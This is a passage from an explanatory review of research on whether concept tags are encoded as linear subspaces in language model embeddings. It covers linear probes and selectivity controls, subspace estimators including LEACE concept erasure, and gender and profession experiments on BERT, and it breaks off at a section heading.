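# Whether concept tags in language model embeddings form a structured linear subspace

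## Tags, embeddings and subspaces

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It turns every fragment of the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and transforms those vectors many times before it makes a prediction. People describe the same text with discrete labels, such as "mammal" for *dog*, "past tense" for *walked* and "negative" for a restaurant review. A tag is any such label, and a tag set is the list of mutually exclusive values one label can take, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}.

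Researchers have long suspected that embedding vectors represent tags in an orderly way. In the most optimistic version of this idea, each tag set uses only a few of the thousands of available directions, its values form a regular pattern within them, and the vector of a text with several tags is a sum with one term per tag. If that were right, simple arithmetic would be enough to read or change what a model has encoded about a text.

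### From text to vectors and back

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores one vector of d numbers for every token in its vocabulary and looks up the vector of each token in the text. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage, *bank* has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

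A stack of layers then revises the vectors. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for each position in the text, a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail. The vector after the last layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. This makes it plausible that tags add up too, but doesn't prove it, because the feed-forward part contains a non-linear function. What it adds for a formal, positive text need not be the sum of one vector for "formal" and another for "positive".

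In older work, *embedding* means one fixed vector per word. With transformers, people use it both for the vector the model looks up at the start and for the vectors between layers. It is more useful to define the term broadly, as any vector a model computes for a piece of text. A claim about embeddings is then hard to interpret without knowing which layer and position they come from.

To predict the next token, the model takes the final-layer embedding at the last position of the text x, written u(x). It also stores an unembedding vector v(y) for each possible next token y. It compares the two by their inner product ⟨u(x), v(y)⟩, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In the notation of Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, the probability of y is

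P(y|x) ∝ exp⟨u(x), v(y)⟩,

where the sign ∝ means that one divides by the total over all tokens so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the softmax formula. It has a simple consequence for any two candidate tokens:

log P(queen|x) − log P(king|x) = ⟨u(x), v(queen) − v(king)⟩.

The choice between *queen* and *king* depends on how far u(x) extends along a single direction, the difference between the two unembedding vectors. So some linear structure at the last layer follows from how the model makes predictions. The formula does not guarantee this for earlier layers, yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch as an open problem.

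### Directions, subspaces and projections

Three numbers fix a point in a room: its distances along two adjoining walls and its height, all measured from a corner of the floor. The arrow from the corner to the point is a vector, and its direction is where it points, regardless of its length. The span of a set of vectors is everything one can reach by stretching, shrinking, reversing and adding them. One vector spans a line through the corner, and two vectors that lie on the floor along different lines span the plane of the floor. A line or plane that passes through the corner and extends forever is a subspace.

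If a lamp hangs at (3, 4, 2), its projection onto the floor is the spot directly beneath it, (3, 4, 0). Subtracting this projection from the lamp's vector leaves the vertical arrow (0, 0, 2). The inner product of the lamp's vector with the vertical arrow (0, 0, 1) is 2, the lamp's height. In general, the inner product with an arrow of length one measures how far a vector extends in that arrow's direction, and it is zero for two arrows at right angles.

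Embeddings obey the same rules, but with thousands of numbers instead of three. A tag subspace is the span of a few directions that supposedly hold the information about a tag set. The simplest picture of one, in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is a plane whose horizontal axis gives a verb's lemma (its dictionary form) and whose vertical axis gives its number, singular or plural. Setting every vertical coordinate to zero moves *walk* and *walks* to the same point but keeps *walk* and *go* apart. For a tag set with k values, the paper uses a subspace of k − 1 dimensions. Two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane, so the four values of {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, with one vector each, need three dimensions once their average is subtracted.

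The model's output depends on the final embeddings and the unembedding vectors only through their inner products. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that one can stretch and skew all the unembedding vectors with an invertible matrix, apply the matching inverse transformation to the final embeddings, and get exactly the same predictions. This changes angles and lengths but preserves lines, planes and sums. A claim that two tags are at right angles therefore needs a reason for preferring one inner product over the others, while a claim that two tags add exactly holds whichever inner product is used.

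### What researchers have used as tags

Word categories are the most familiar kind of concept tag. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet categories using Gemma and LLaMA-3, open models from Google and Meta. WordNet is a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories.

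Other tags mark grammatical and social attributes, such as the tense or number of a verb, the gender of a noun, or the gender of the person a word refers to. A word doesn't always have exactly one value for such a tag. Guerner and colleagues note that *walked* can be singular or plural depending on the sentence, and that the French adjective *marron* can be masculine or feminine. Many words have no verbal number, so the tag set needs a third value for "not applicable".

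Other tags describe a property of a whole text, such as its language, formality or sentiment. Guerner and colleagues also worked with restaurant reviews that have separate sentiment labels for different aspects of the visit.

The last kind of tag exists only while the model processes a text. Suppose a passage says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks where Bob lives. The model has to track which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that it does this by adding vectors to the embeddings that serve as an index, with one index shared by Alice and France and another by Bob and Thailand. The index isn't part of a word's meaning, and Bob may well get a different one in the next text. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024)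 reports that information about the order in which entities appear lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

### From king and queen to the linear subspace hypothesis

The idea that a label corresponds to a step in vector space became famous through word analogies. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors in the input layer of an early neural language model. When they subtracted the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and added the vector for *woman*, the result was very close to the vector for *queen*. They explained this by proposing that every relation has a constant offset, so that *man* differs from *woman* as *king* differs from *queen*, and the four words form a parallelogram. Their method correctly answered almost 40% of a set of questions about grammatical forms, which is remarkable for simple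 addition and subtraction, although it failed on most of the questions. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), which introduced word2vec, aimed to design models in which such arithmetic works better.

The evidence for word-vector analogies was somewhat weaker than the enthusiasm for them suggested. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, another well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, argued that the usual test fails to separate two possible properties of embeddings. The first is that the arrow from a country to a city may point roughly the same way even for mismatched pairs such as France and London. The second is that correct pairs, such as France and Paris or China and Beijing, may share a regular relation of their own. They measured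 the two separately and still found regularities in several popular embeddings.

In 2025, Feucht, Wallace and Bau tested the old arithmetic on Llama-2-7b, a modern language model, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. Using the model's raw internal embeddings, read at the last token of each word, they reached at best about 50% accuracy on relations such as country and capital. When they transformed the embeddings with a matrix built from the weights of attention components that copy word meanings, accuracy rose to roughly the level the model reaches when asked the question directly. A similar matrix for spelling raised accuracy on analogies like *code : coding = dance : dancing* from around 30% to around 80%. It seems that the regular offsets lie in part of the embedding and the rest of the vector obscures them.

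Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, had already moved from offsets to subspaces. To remove gender stereotypes from 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, they took ten word pairs such as *she* and *he*, computed the difference for each pair, and looked for the directions along which these differences vary most. A single direction accounted for most of the variation, far more than chance would give for ten random vectors. They then took words that ought to be neutral, such as *nurse*, and subtracted each one's projection onto that direction. They noted that the ten differences are not parallel, partly because some words have other meanings, such as *grandfather* used as a verb about regulations.

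The method assumes that gender information lies in a linear subspace. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) named and tested this assumption in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*. They built versions of the method with five non-linear functions, and none did noticeably better than the linear version. This is decent evidence against non-linear alternatives of that type, but weaker evidence that the linear subspace captures all gender information, since other researchers had by then found gender bias remaining in the vectors after the method was applied. Guerner and colleagues state a general version of the hypothesis for language models, in which all the information about a concept lies in a linear subspace.

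A broader slogan, the "linear representation hypothesis", has since become dominant. Lee and colleagues counted 5 papers that used the phrase up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis, that a network represents every feature as a direction, is false because several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that networks represent some features as directions, is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers who make such claims to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, and whether the claim concerns what one can decode from the embedding or what the model does with it.

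### Five separate claims

Park and colleagues (2023) distinguished three meanings of "linear representation": a concept corresponds to a shared subspace, a linear classifier can measure it, or adding a vector can change it. For tags, it helps to divide the idea further into five claims.

1. **Readable.** A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled embeddings, can predict the tag for new examples.
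2. **Confined.** The information about the tag lies in a small subspace, and the rest of the embedding holds none of it.
3. **Arranged.** The values of a tag set take up positions that one could have predicted, for example at equal distances from each other.
4. **Additive.** The vector for a combination of tags is a common mean plus one vector per tag.
5. **Used.** The model's predictions depend on this structure, so that a change inside the subspace changes the output accordingly.

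The first claim is by far the easiest to establish. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) argues, for analogies, that requiring a plane to separate two groups of words is a weaker condition than requiring parallel offsets between them. But the first claim implies little else, as we can see from a hypothetical model with three-dimensional embeddings and six types of text.

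| Text | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| formal, negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| formal, neutral | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| formal, positive | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| informal, negative | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| informal, neutral | 1 | −5 | 2 |
| informal, positive | 2 | −3 | 4 |

The first number gives the sentiment perfectly, so a linear probe would score 100%. But a lookup table could also recover the sentiment from the second number alone, or from the third, and in fact no line or plane in this space holds all of it. The three sentiment values form neither a scale nor an equilateral triangle, because on average the neutral texts lie about 7.6 units from both the negative and the positive ones, which are only 2.2 units apart. Additivity also fails, because the step from negative to positive is (2, 3, 1) for formal texts and (2, −3, −3) for informal ones. Finally, if these are final-layer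 embeddings and every unembedding vector has a zero in first place, the first number, which the probe uses, drops out of every inner product, and changing it changes no prediction.

Correlations between concepts complicate testing for confinement. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language in which *walk* occurs only in the plural and *go* only in the singular, as *goes*, so the lemma reveals the number. Erasing the number axis still leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number on the lemma axis. A tag that remains readable after its subspace is removed may therefore be readable only because it is correlated with something else, and the subspace could still be the right one.

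Additivity requires that the steps from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* be equal in length as well as parallel. Trager and colleagues treat the four words as a grid of two tag sets, gender and royalty, and show that their embeddings form a parallelogram exactly when subtracting the mean and the single-tag vectors from each one leaves no remainder.

It also matters which tags one adds. Formal and positive belong to different sets, and a text can be both. Similarly, *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations of language (English or French) and gender (male or female). Mammal and bird belong to the same set, and no animal is both, so there is no combined embedding for their sum to match. Because one subtracts the common mean first, the tag vectors in a set sum to zero when each value has equal weight. Adding the vectors for male and female therefore gives zero,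 and in a set of mammal, bird, reptile and fish, adding mammal to bird gives the same result as subtracting both reptile and fish. A text that mentions a dog and a sparrow contains both the mammal and bird tags, but they apply to different animals, and the sum alone would not preserve which tag belongs to which animal.

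## Finding a tag's subspace from labelled embeddings

Researchers have to estimate a tag's subspace from labelled examples, and different methods can return different subspaces for the same tag in the same model. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) ran five common methods on the same embeddings and measured how much the resulting subspaces differ. Their procedure has four steps.

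1. Collect texts with known tags, run them through the model, and save the embeddings from one layer and position.
2. Give one part of the data to an estimator, which returns a subspace and a matrix P that projects onto it.
3. Split every other embedding x into the part inside the subspace, Px, and the remainder, (I − P)x, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Train new classifiers on each part and score them on a third set of examples that neither the estimator nor the classifiers have seen.

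If the classifiers predict the tag well from Px, but do no better from the remainder than always guessing the most common value, that is good evidence that the subspace holds the tag.

### What a probe's accuracy can hide

The classifiers in the last step are usually linear probes. For a tag set with k values, a linear probe has one weight vector wⱼ and one number bⱼ per value, and it computes

P(tag = j | x) ∝ exp(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ).

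Training adjusts the weights until the correct tags get high probabilities. Some researchers prefer a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a non-linear layer and can fit more complicated patterns.

A probe can score well by memorising the tag that each word usually takes. The word *the* is almost always a determiner, so a probe that recognises the word from its embedding can repeat the tag from the training data, even if the embedding contains nothing about parts of speech beyond the word's identity. To measure this problem, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from a set of 45 part-of-speech tags, so that *dog* might count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's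 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the MLP could have got most of its score by memorising.

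Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to recognise in the first layer. The probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6, on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, so 96% accuracy is weak evidence that a model learned anything about parts of speech in training.

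Selectivity assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags, an assumption that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. Its prompting-based method scored 74% on a control task with random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. Embeddings encode word identity, which may explain part of a control score. Selectivity is therefore safer to use as a warning about memorisation than as a measure of how much structure an embedding has.

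Researchers still measure the selectivity of linear probes on modern models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that for German words in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, selectivity for inflection rises from 0.29 at the input to 0.60 at the last layer. Selectivity for the lexeme (which dictionary word it is) stays below 0.12. That makes sense, since identifying the lexeme is close to memorising words.

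A control helps only if it tests for the shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could use position, because embeddings from early in a chain of reasoning had the "success" label more often than later ones. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among embeddings at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat this control. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied tags of whole passages, such as whether a text expresses ambition or envy. As controls, they trained probes on shuffled labels and on embeddings of scrambled text. They also compressed the embeddings and found that probes with fewer than 80 parameters still had good accuracy.

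### Five estimators

A linear probe is also the simplest estimator, because its weight vectors span a subspace. The other four methods start from averages and covariances. Here μⱼ is the mean embedding of tag value j, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how each pair of coordinates varies together. Σ is the sum of Σ_b, the covariance of the class means, and Σ_w, the covariance within classes. The one-hot label z is a list of k numbers with a 1 for the correct value and 0 everywhere else.

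| Estimator | What defines the subspace | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logistic regression (MLR) | the probe's weight vectors w₁, …, w_k | the probability of the correct tags |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | leading eigenvectors of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b | variance between classes relative to variance within them |
| Principal components of class means (CPCA) | μ₁, …, μ_k | how much of the spread of the class means it captures |
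| Covariance with one-hot labels (COV) | the columns of Cov(x, z) | how strongly its directions covary with the tag |
| LEACE | P = W⁻¹UUᵀW, with W = Σ^(−1/2) | the smallest edit that removes every linear trace of the tag |

For the first four, a standard matrix factorisation turns the listed vectors into perpendicular unit vectors. If these are the columns of a matrix U, the projection is P = UUᵀ.

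LDA finds directions in which the class means are far apart relative to the scatter within each class. With two tag values, it gives the single direction Σ_w⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains how this direction relates to logistic regression. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no direction separates them better, and logistic regression gives the same direction with enough data. With fewer examples than dimensions and a weak penalty on large weights, logistic regression instead approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes' training examples.

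CPCA and COV both use the class means. Column j of Cov(x, z) equals pⱼ(μⱼ − μ), where pⱼ is the share of examples with value j, so COV measures each class mean from the overall mean μ and weights it by the class's frequency. If CPCA also subtracts μ from the class means, both methods give the same subspace.

LEACE comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to delete a tag from embeddings and leave everything else alone. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived it in three moves. First, whiten the data: subtract μ and multiply by W, which gives every direction the same variance and removes all correlations. Second, project onto the span of W·Cov(x, z), the whitened directions that covary with the tag; here U holds perpendicular unit vectors for that span. Third, unwhiten by multiplying by W⁻¹. Subtracting the result from the original gives the erased embedding,

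r(x) = x − W⁻¹UUᵀW(x − μ).

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the class means are equal. Equal means are enough because, for any convex loss function, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every embedding were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, those replacements are identical, so the classifier can only make a constant guess. The paper also proves that, among all maps of the form Ax + b that make the class means equal, LEACE moves the embeddings least in mean squared distance.

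As with the four animal classes, k values need at most k − 1 dimensions once their average is subtracted. LDA, COV, LEACE and the centred version of CPCA all subtract it, because they work with the differences μⱼ − μ. In logistic regression, adding the same vector to every wⱼ multiplies all k exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Subtracting the average weight vector therefore doesn't change the probabilities, and k − 1 directions remain.

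LEACE can use far fewer dimensions than an older method that trains a probe, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, LEACE used 17 dimensions. The older method had deleted 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, and a new probe could still predict the tags better than a constant guess.

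Reading a tag can take far fewer than k − 1 dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, reduced ELMo and BERT embeddings to as few dimensions as possible before passing them to an MLP. For 45 part-of-speech tags, ten or fewer dimensions were enough to get within five percentage points of the best accuracy, while random control tags usually took 128 or more. This is compatible with the LEACE result. Even a linear probe can tell 45 clusters apart in a plane if they sit around a circle, since a straight line can separate each one from the rest. Erasing every linear trace takes more dimensions, because one has to remove all those that the class means span.

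### The direction that reads a tag and the direction that moves with it

Estimators based on classifiers can disagree with those based on class means, even with unlimited data. Suppose a model used two-dimensional embeddings and placed six verb forms as follows.

| Verb | Present | Past |
|---|---|---|
| walk | (−4, −3) | (−2, −3) |
| eat | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| sing | (2, 3) | (4, 3) |

Going from present to past adds 2 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so COV gives the horizontal axis, (1, 0). But the first number also depends on the verb, so no threshold on it classifies more than four of the six forms correctly. A classifier can do better by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 for every past form and −1 for every present form. Its direction is (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the COV direction.

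Projecting out the classifier's direction doesn't fully erase tense. It leaves each point's position along the diagonal (1, 1), and a threshold on that position still classifies four of the six points correctly. Projecting out the horizontal axis does erase tense, because it leaves only the second number, which is the same for both tenses. LEACE combines the two by measuring tense as the first number minus the second and subtracting that amount from the first number. *Walk* and *walked* both end up at (−3, −3). The subtracted amounts identify tense perfectly, and the embeddings no longer contain any information about it.

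*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses "filter" for the direction from which a classifier reads a concept, and "pattern" for the direction in which embeddings move when the concept changes. It argues that the pattern is usually better for specifying a concept. Its results on Waterbirds, an image benchmark, improved steadily as the direction used shifted from the filter to the pattern.

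The same relationship holds for any number of tag values. It follows from the formulas that LEACE projects onto the span of Cov(x, z), the same subspace COV finds. COV projects each point orthogonally, while LEACE projects obliquely, so that its result depends only on the directions LDA would use. LEACE should therefore retain what LDA retains and leak what COV leaks.

### Gender and profession in BERT

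Naowarat and colleagues tested this on short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. For each biography, they took one BERT embedding, at the marker token the model adds to the start of the text. They estimated the subspaces on the training set, trained the probes on the development set, and computed the scores on the test set.

They defined four measures. Retention is a probe's accuracy in predicting the tag from inside its subspace, and leakage is its accuracy from the rest of the embedding. These two test whether the subspace contains the tag. The other two are error rates for predicting a second tag. Purity is the error from inside the first tag's subspace, where a high value is good, and interference is the error from the rest of the embedding, where a low value is good.

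| Subspace | Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | best possible | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| | random directions | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| | MLR | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| | LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| | CPCA | 99.2 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| | COV | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Profession | best possible | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
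| | random directions | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| | MLR | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| | LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| | CPCA | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| | COV | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |

All values are percentages. The best possible retention is the accuracy on the whole embedding, and the best possible leakage is the accuracy from always guessing the most common value. Some retention scores slightly exceed the "best possible" because probes with fewer inputs generalise better.

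The subspaces found by logistic regression and LEACE both retain 99.3% accuracy for gender. But removing the logistic regression subspace barely lowers a new probe's accuracy, from 99.1% on the full embedding to 98.7%, while removing the LEACE subspace lowers it to 58.6%. For profession, this leakage is 63.8% with logistic regression and 30.0% with LEACE, the same as a constant guess. LEACE also matches LDA on retention and purity, and matches COV on leakage, to the decimal, as the formulas predict.

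High retention is weaker evidence that a subspace is specific to its tag when the subspace has many dimensions. A random subspace of the same size as the profession subspace allows 53.4% accuracy on profession and more than 95% on gender.

The two tags also interfere with each other unequally. Removing the gender subspace with LEACE raises the error on profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, while removing the profession subspace raises the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Part of the reason is that the profession subspace has 27 dimensions and the gender subspace has one, so the profession subspace has more room for information about the other tag. Professions also differ in their share of women, so their mean embeddings probably differ partly along gender. Gender is as readable in the CPCA and COV profession subspaces as in the full embedding. Someone who looked only at the gender subspace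 would conclude that the two tags are separate.

### Why zero leakage fails on new data

The proof behind LEACE covers only the data used to compute the means and covariances, so it doesn't rule out the 58.6% on new data, where a constant guess gets 53.5%. Erasure makes the class means coincide on the data used to fit it, but they differ slightly in a new sample, and a new probe with hundreds of dimensions to search can find the difference. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe on the fitting data is bound to score at chance, so such a result is no evidence about new data. Earlier work on erasure often trained its probes on the same data as the eraser, which made the problem hard to see.

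The gap can be much wider. When Naowarat and colleagues repeated the test on a version of BERT with extra training on the profession task, leakage after LEACE rose to 68.5% for gender and 38.0% for profession. In the speech model HuBERT, leakage was 29.6% for 39 speech sounds that appeared in all three data sets, compared with 7.8% for a constant guess. For speakers, it was 54.4%, compared with 2.7%. They had estimated the speaker subspace from 40 speakers, while the probes had to tell apart 40 different ones. When they estimated it from the probes' own training data, leakage fell to the minimum.

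Using more speakers reduced leakage only somewhat. With 1,172 speakers and a 40-dimensional subspace, leakage was still 39.7%. It fell to 3.7% only when the subspace had 700 of the 768 dimensions, and by then the error on speech sounds had risen from about 12% to 37%. This is worrying for tags with an open-ended list of values, such as names or languages. For tags such as tense or number, where one can collect examples of every value, I expect the milder losses seen with gender and profession.

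Matching the class means also leaves a tag detectable in two ways. First, *MANCE* (2026) points out that two classes with the same mean can still differ in how widely their embeddings scatter, which a non-linear probe can use. Second, a tag that is hidden across the whole dataset can remain detectable within groups. When He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, they could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They proved that, for two correlated binary labels, no edit can remove the linear traces of one label both overall and within each value of the other while preserving a linear signal for the other.

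### More than one subspace for the same tag

Several different subspaces can retain a tag equally well, so speaking of "the" gender subspace of BERT is risky. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the embeddings. Redundancy may be part of the reason, but the verb example shows that leakage can occur without a second copy of the tag. Tense moves those embeddings in only one direction, and the classifier's direction leaks because it also has to cancel out differences between verbs. LEACE can remove nearly all linear information about gender along one dimension, which suggests that something similar happens in BERT.

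Most methods in studies of subspace shape select subspaces for retention alone, but another subspace with the same retention might have a different internal structure. Hernandez and Andreas used such a method. They reported that in many layers, the part-of-speech subspace contains a smaller one, about half the size, that is enough to tell verb tags apart, and they took this as a sign that the model arranges tags in a hierarchy. Naowarat and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions about shape only if leakage is also low.

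I think class means are better than probe weights for testing claims about arrangement and additivity, because those claims concern where embeddings lie, and a class mean is the average position of a set of embeddings. Probe weights are not positions, and the angle between two weight vectors partly reflects unrelated variation that the probe cancels. Angles between class means depend on the choice of coordinates, but they still describe where the embeddings lie.

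Class means also seem to give more stable directions than probe weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measured how well directions estimated from different data agree. For English text in one model, the agreement was 0.79 for differences between class means and 0.33 for probe weights. Mean differences agreed better in most of the paper's comparisons, although some were too noisy to be conclusive. The paper selected layers where the mean differences agreed best on other topics, which somewhat biased the comparison in their favour.

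### How the subspaces relate to training

The measures so far describe a finished model. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed tag subspaces during training, using 19 snapshots each of two small open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Seven of their 12 tasks had discrete tags, such as part of speech, named-entity type and noun category, and the other five had numerical targets, such as word frequency. For each task, layer and snapshot, they trained a linear probe, subtracted the average weight vector, and kept the remaining k − 1 directions, or a single direction for the numerical targets.

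They wanted to know whether the training objective is especially sensitive to these directions. For a given text, the gradient g is the vector that shows how the next-token prediction loss responds to small changes in an embedding. They computed the share of squared gradient length inside the subspace,

π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²,

where both sums run over many positions in many texts. A random subspace of m dimensions in a d-dimensional embedding would get a share of m/d on average. For part of speech in Pythia-410M, that is 15/1024, or about 1.5%. They took the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between π and this baseline, then subtracted the same quantity for a probe trained on a control task with random labels. The result, which they named Concept Energy, is positive if the loss is more sensitive to the tag's directions than to directions that merely help to memorise words.

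Concept Energy in Pythia-1B was positive in 59% of layers and snapshots during the first 32 training steps, and in 90% from step 64 onward. Results for Pythia-410M were similar. The effects are modest. For part of speech in Pythia-410M, the median after step 64 was 0.38, which means the subspace's share was about 1.3 times that of its control. For word frequency, it was about twice that of the control.

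Wang and colleagues also found that the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in probe selectivity in 11 of the 12 tasks for Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 for Pythia-1B. This is consistent with the loss first pushing on the relevant directions and the tag becoming readable afterwards. However, the result depends on using the first peak, and almost half of the layers had more than one. The counts drop to 8 and 7 with the highest peak, and to 4 and 4 with the point at which half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated. For two of the tasks, which concern a word's place in the grammatical structure of its sentence, selectivity stayed below zero throughout, so it is unclear what the "steepest rise" means there.

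The curves kept a similar shape when the researchers used fewer probe directions. For part of speech, curves from at least four of the 15 directions correlated at 0.93 or more with the originals in the typical layer. But the subspaces all come from probe weights, the type of estimator that leaked badly in BERT, so the loss may be just as sensitive to information about the same tags elsewhere in the embedding. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a tag. Showing that requires an experiment that changes the embedding and observes the output.

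## How the tags of one set are arranged: simplices and hierarchies

Suppose we have one vector each for animal, mammal and reptile. To tell whether they form a pattern, we have to compare their angles and lengths, which depend on the choice of inner product. The best-known results on word categories use an inner product derived from the model's whole vocabulary, and critics have argued that this choice produces much of the pattern by itself.

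### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues (2023) call concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are causally separable because English and French both have words for men and for women. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English to both French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is any inner product that puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles.

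One could estimate directions for a huge number of concepts and search for an inner product that fits them all, but this would be impractical. The paper takes a statistical shortcut instead. Someone who draws a word at random from the vocabulary and learns that it is French learns almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The scores of words on the two concepts should then be uncorrelated across the vocabulary. (They might well correlate in running text, for instance if French texts were mostly about men, so the assumption covers only the list of words.)

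Let a and b be two concept directions among the unembedding vectors, and let Σ now stand for the covariance matrix of all unembedding vectors v(y). If we score each word by ⟨Σ⁻¹a, v(y)⟩ and by ⟨Σ⁻¹b, v(y)⟩, the covariance of the two scores is

(Σ⁻¹a)ᵀ Σ (Σ⁻¹b) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b.

With aᵀΣ⁻¹b as the inner product, being uncorrelated across the vocabulary and being at right angles are the same condition. In practice, one replaces every unembedding vector with

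g(y) = Σ^(−1/2)(v(y) − v̄),

where v̄ is the average unembedding vector, and then uses ordinary inner products. This is the whitening step from LEACE, applied to the vocabulary instead of labelled embeddings, and the final embeddings get the matching inverse transformation.

Whitening can greatly change the angles between vectors. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. If the unembedding vectors are two-dimensional and their coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 across the vocabulary, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10. The two directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

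The choice is also somewhat arbitrary, because the assumption about random words leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to one because they had no principle for choosing other values.

They tested the result on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, including verb forms, country and capital, and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. Inner products were larger between related concepts, such as the ten about verbs, and between capitalisation and most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns. The computation of Σ uses no concept labels, so it wasn't fitted to make particular pairs perpendicular. But whitening may still make most directions nearly perpendicular, whatever they represent.

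### Giving tags a length

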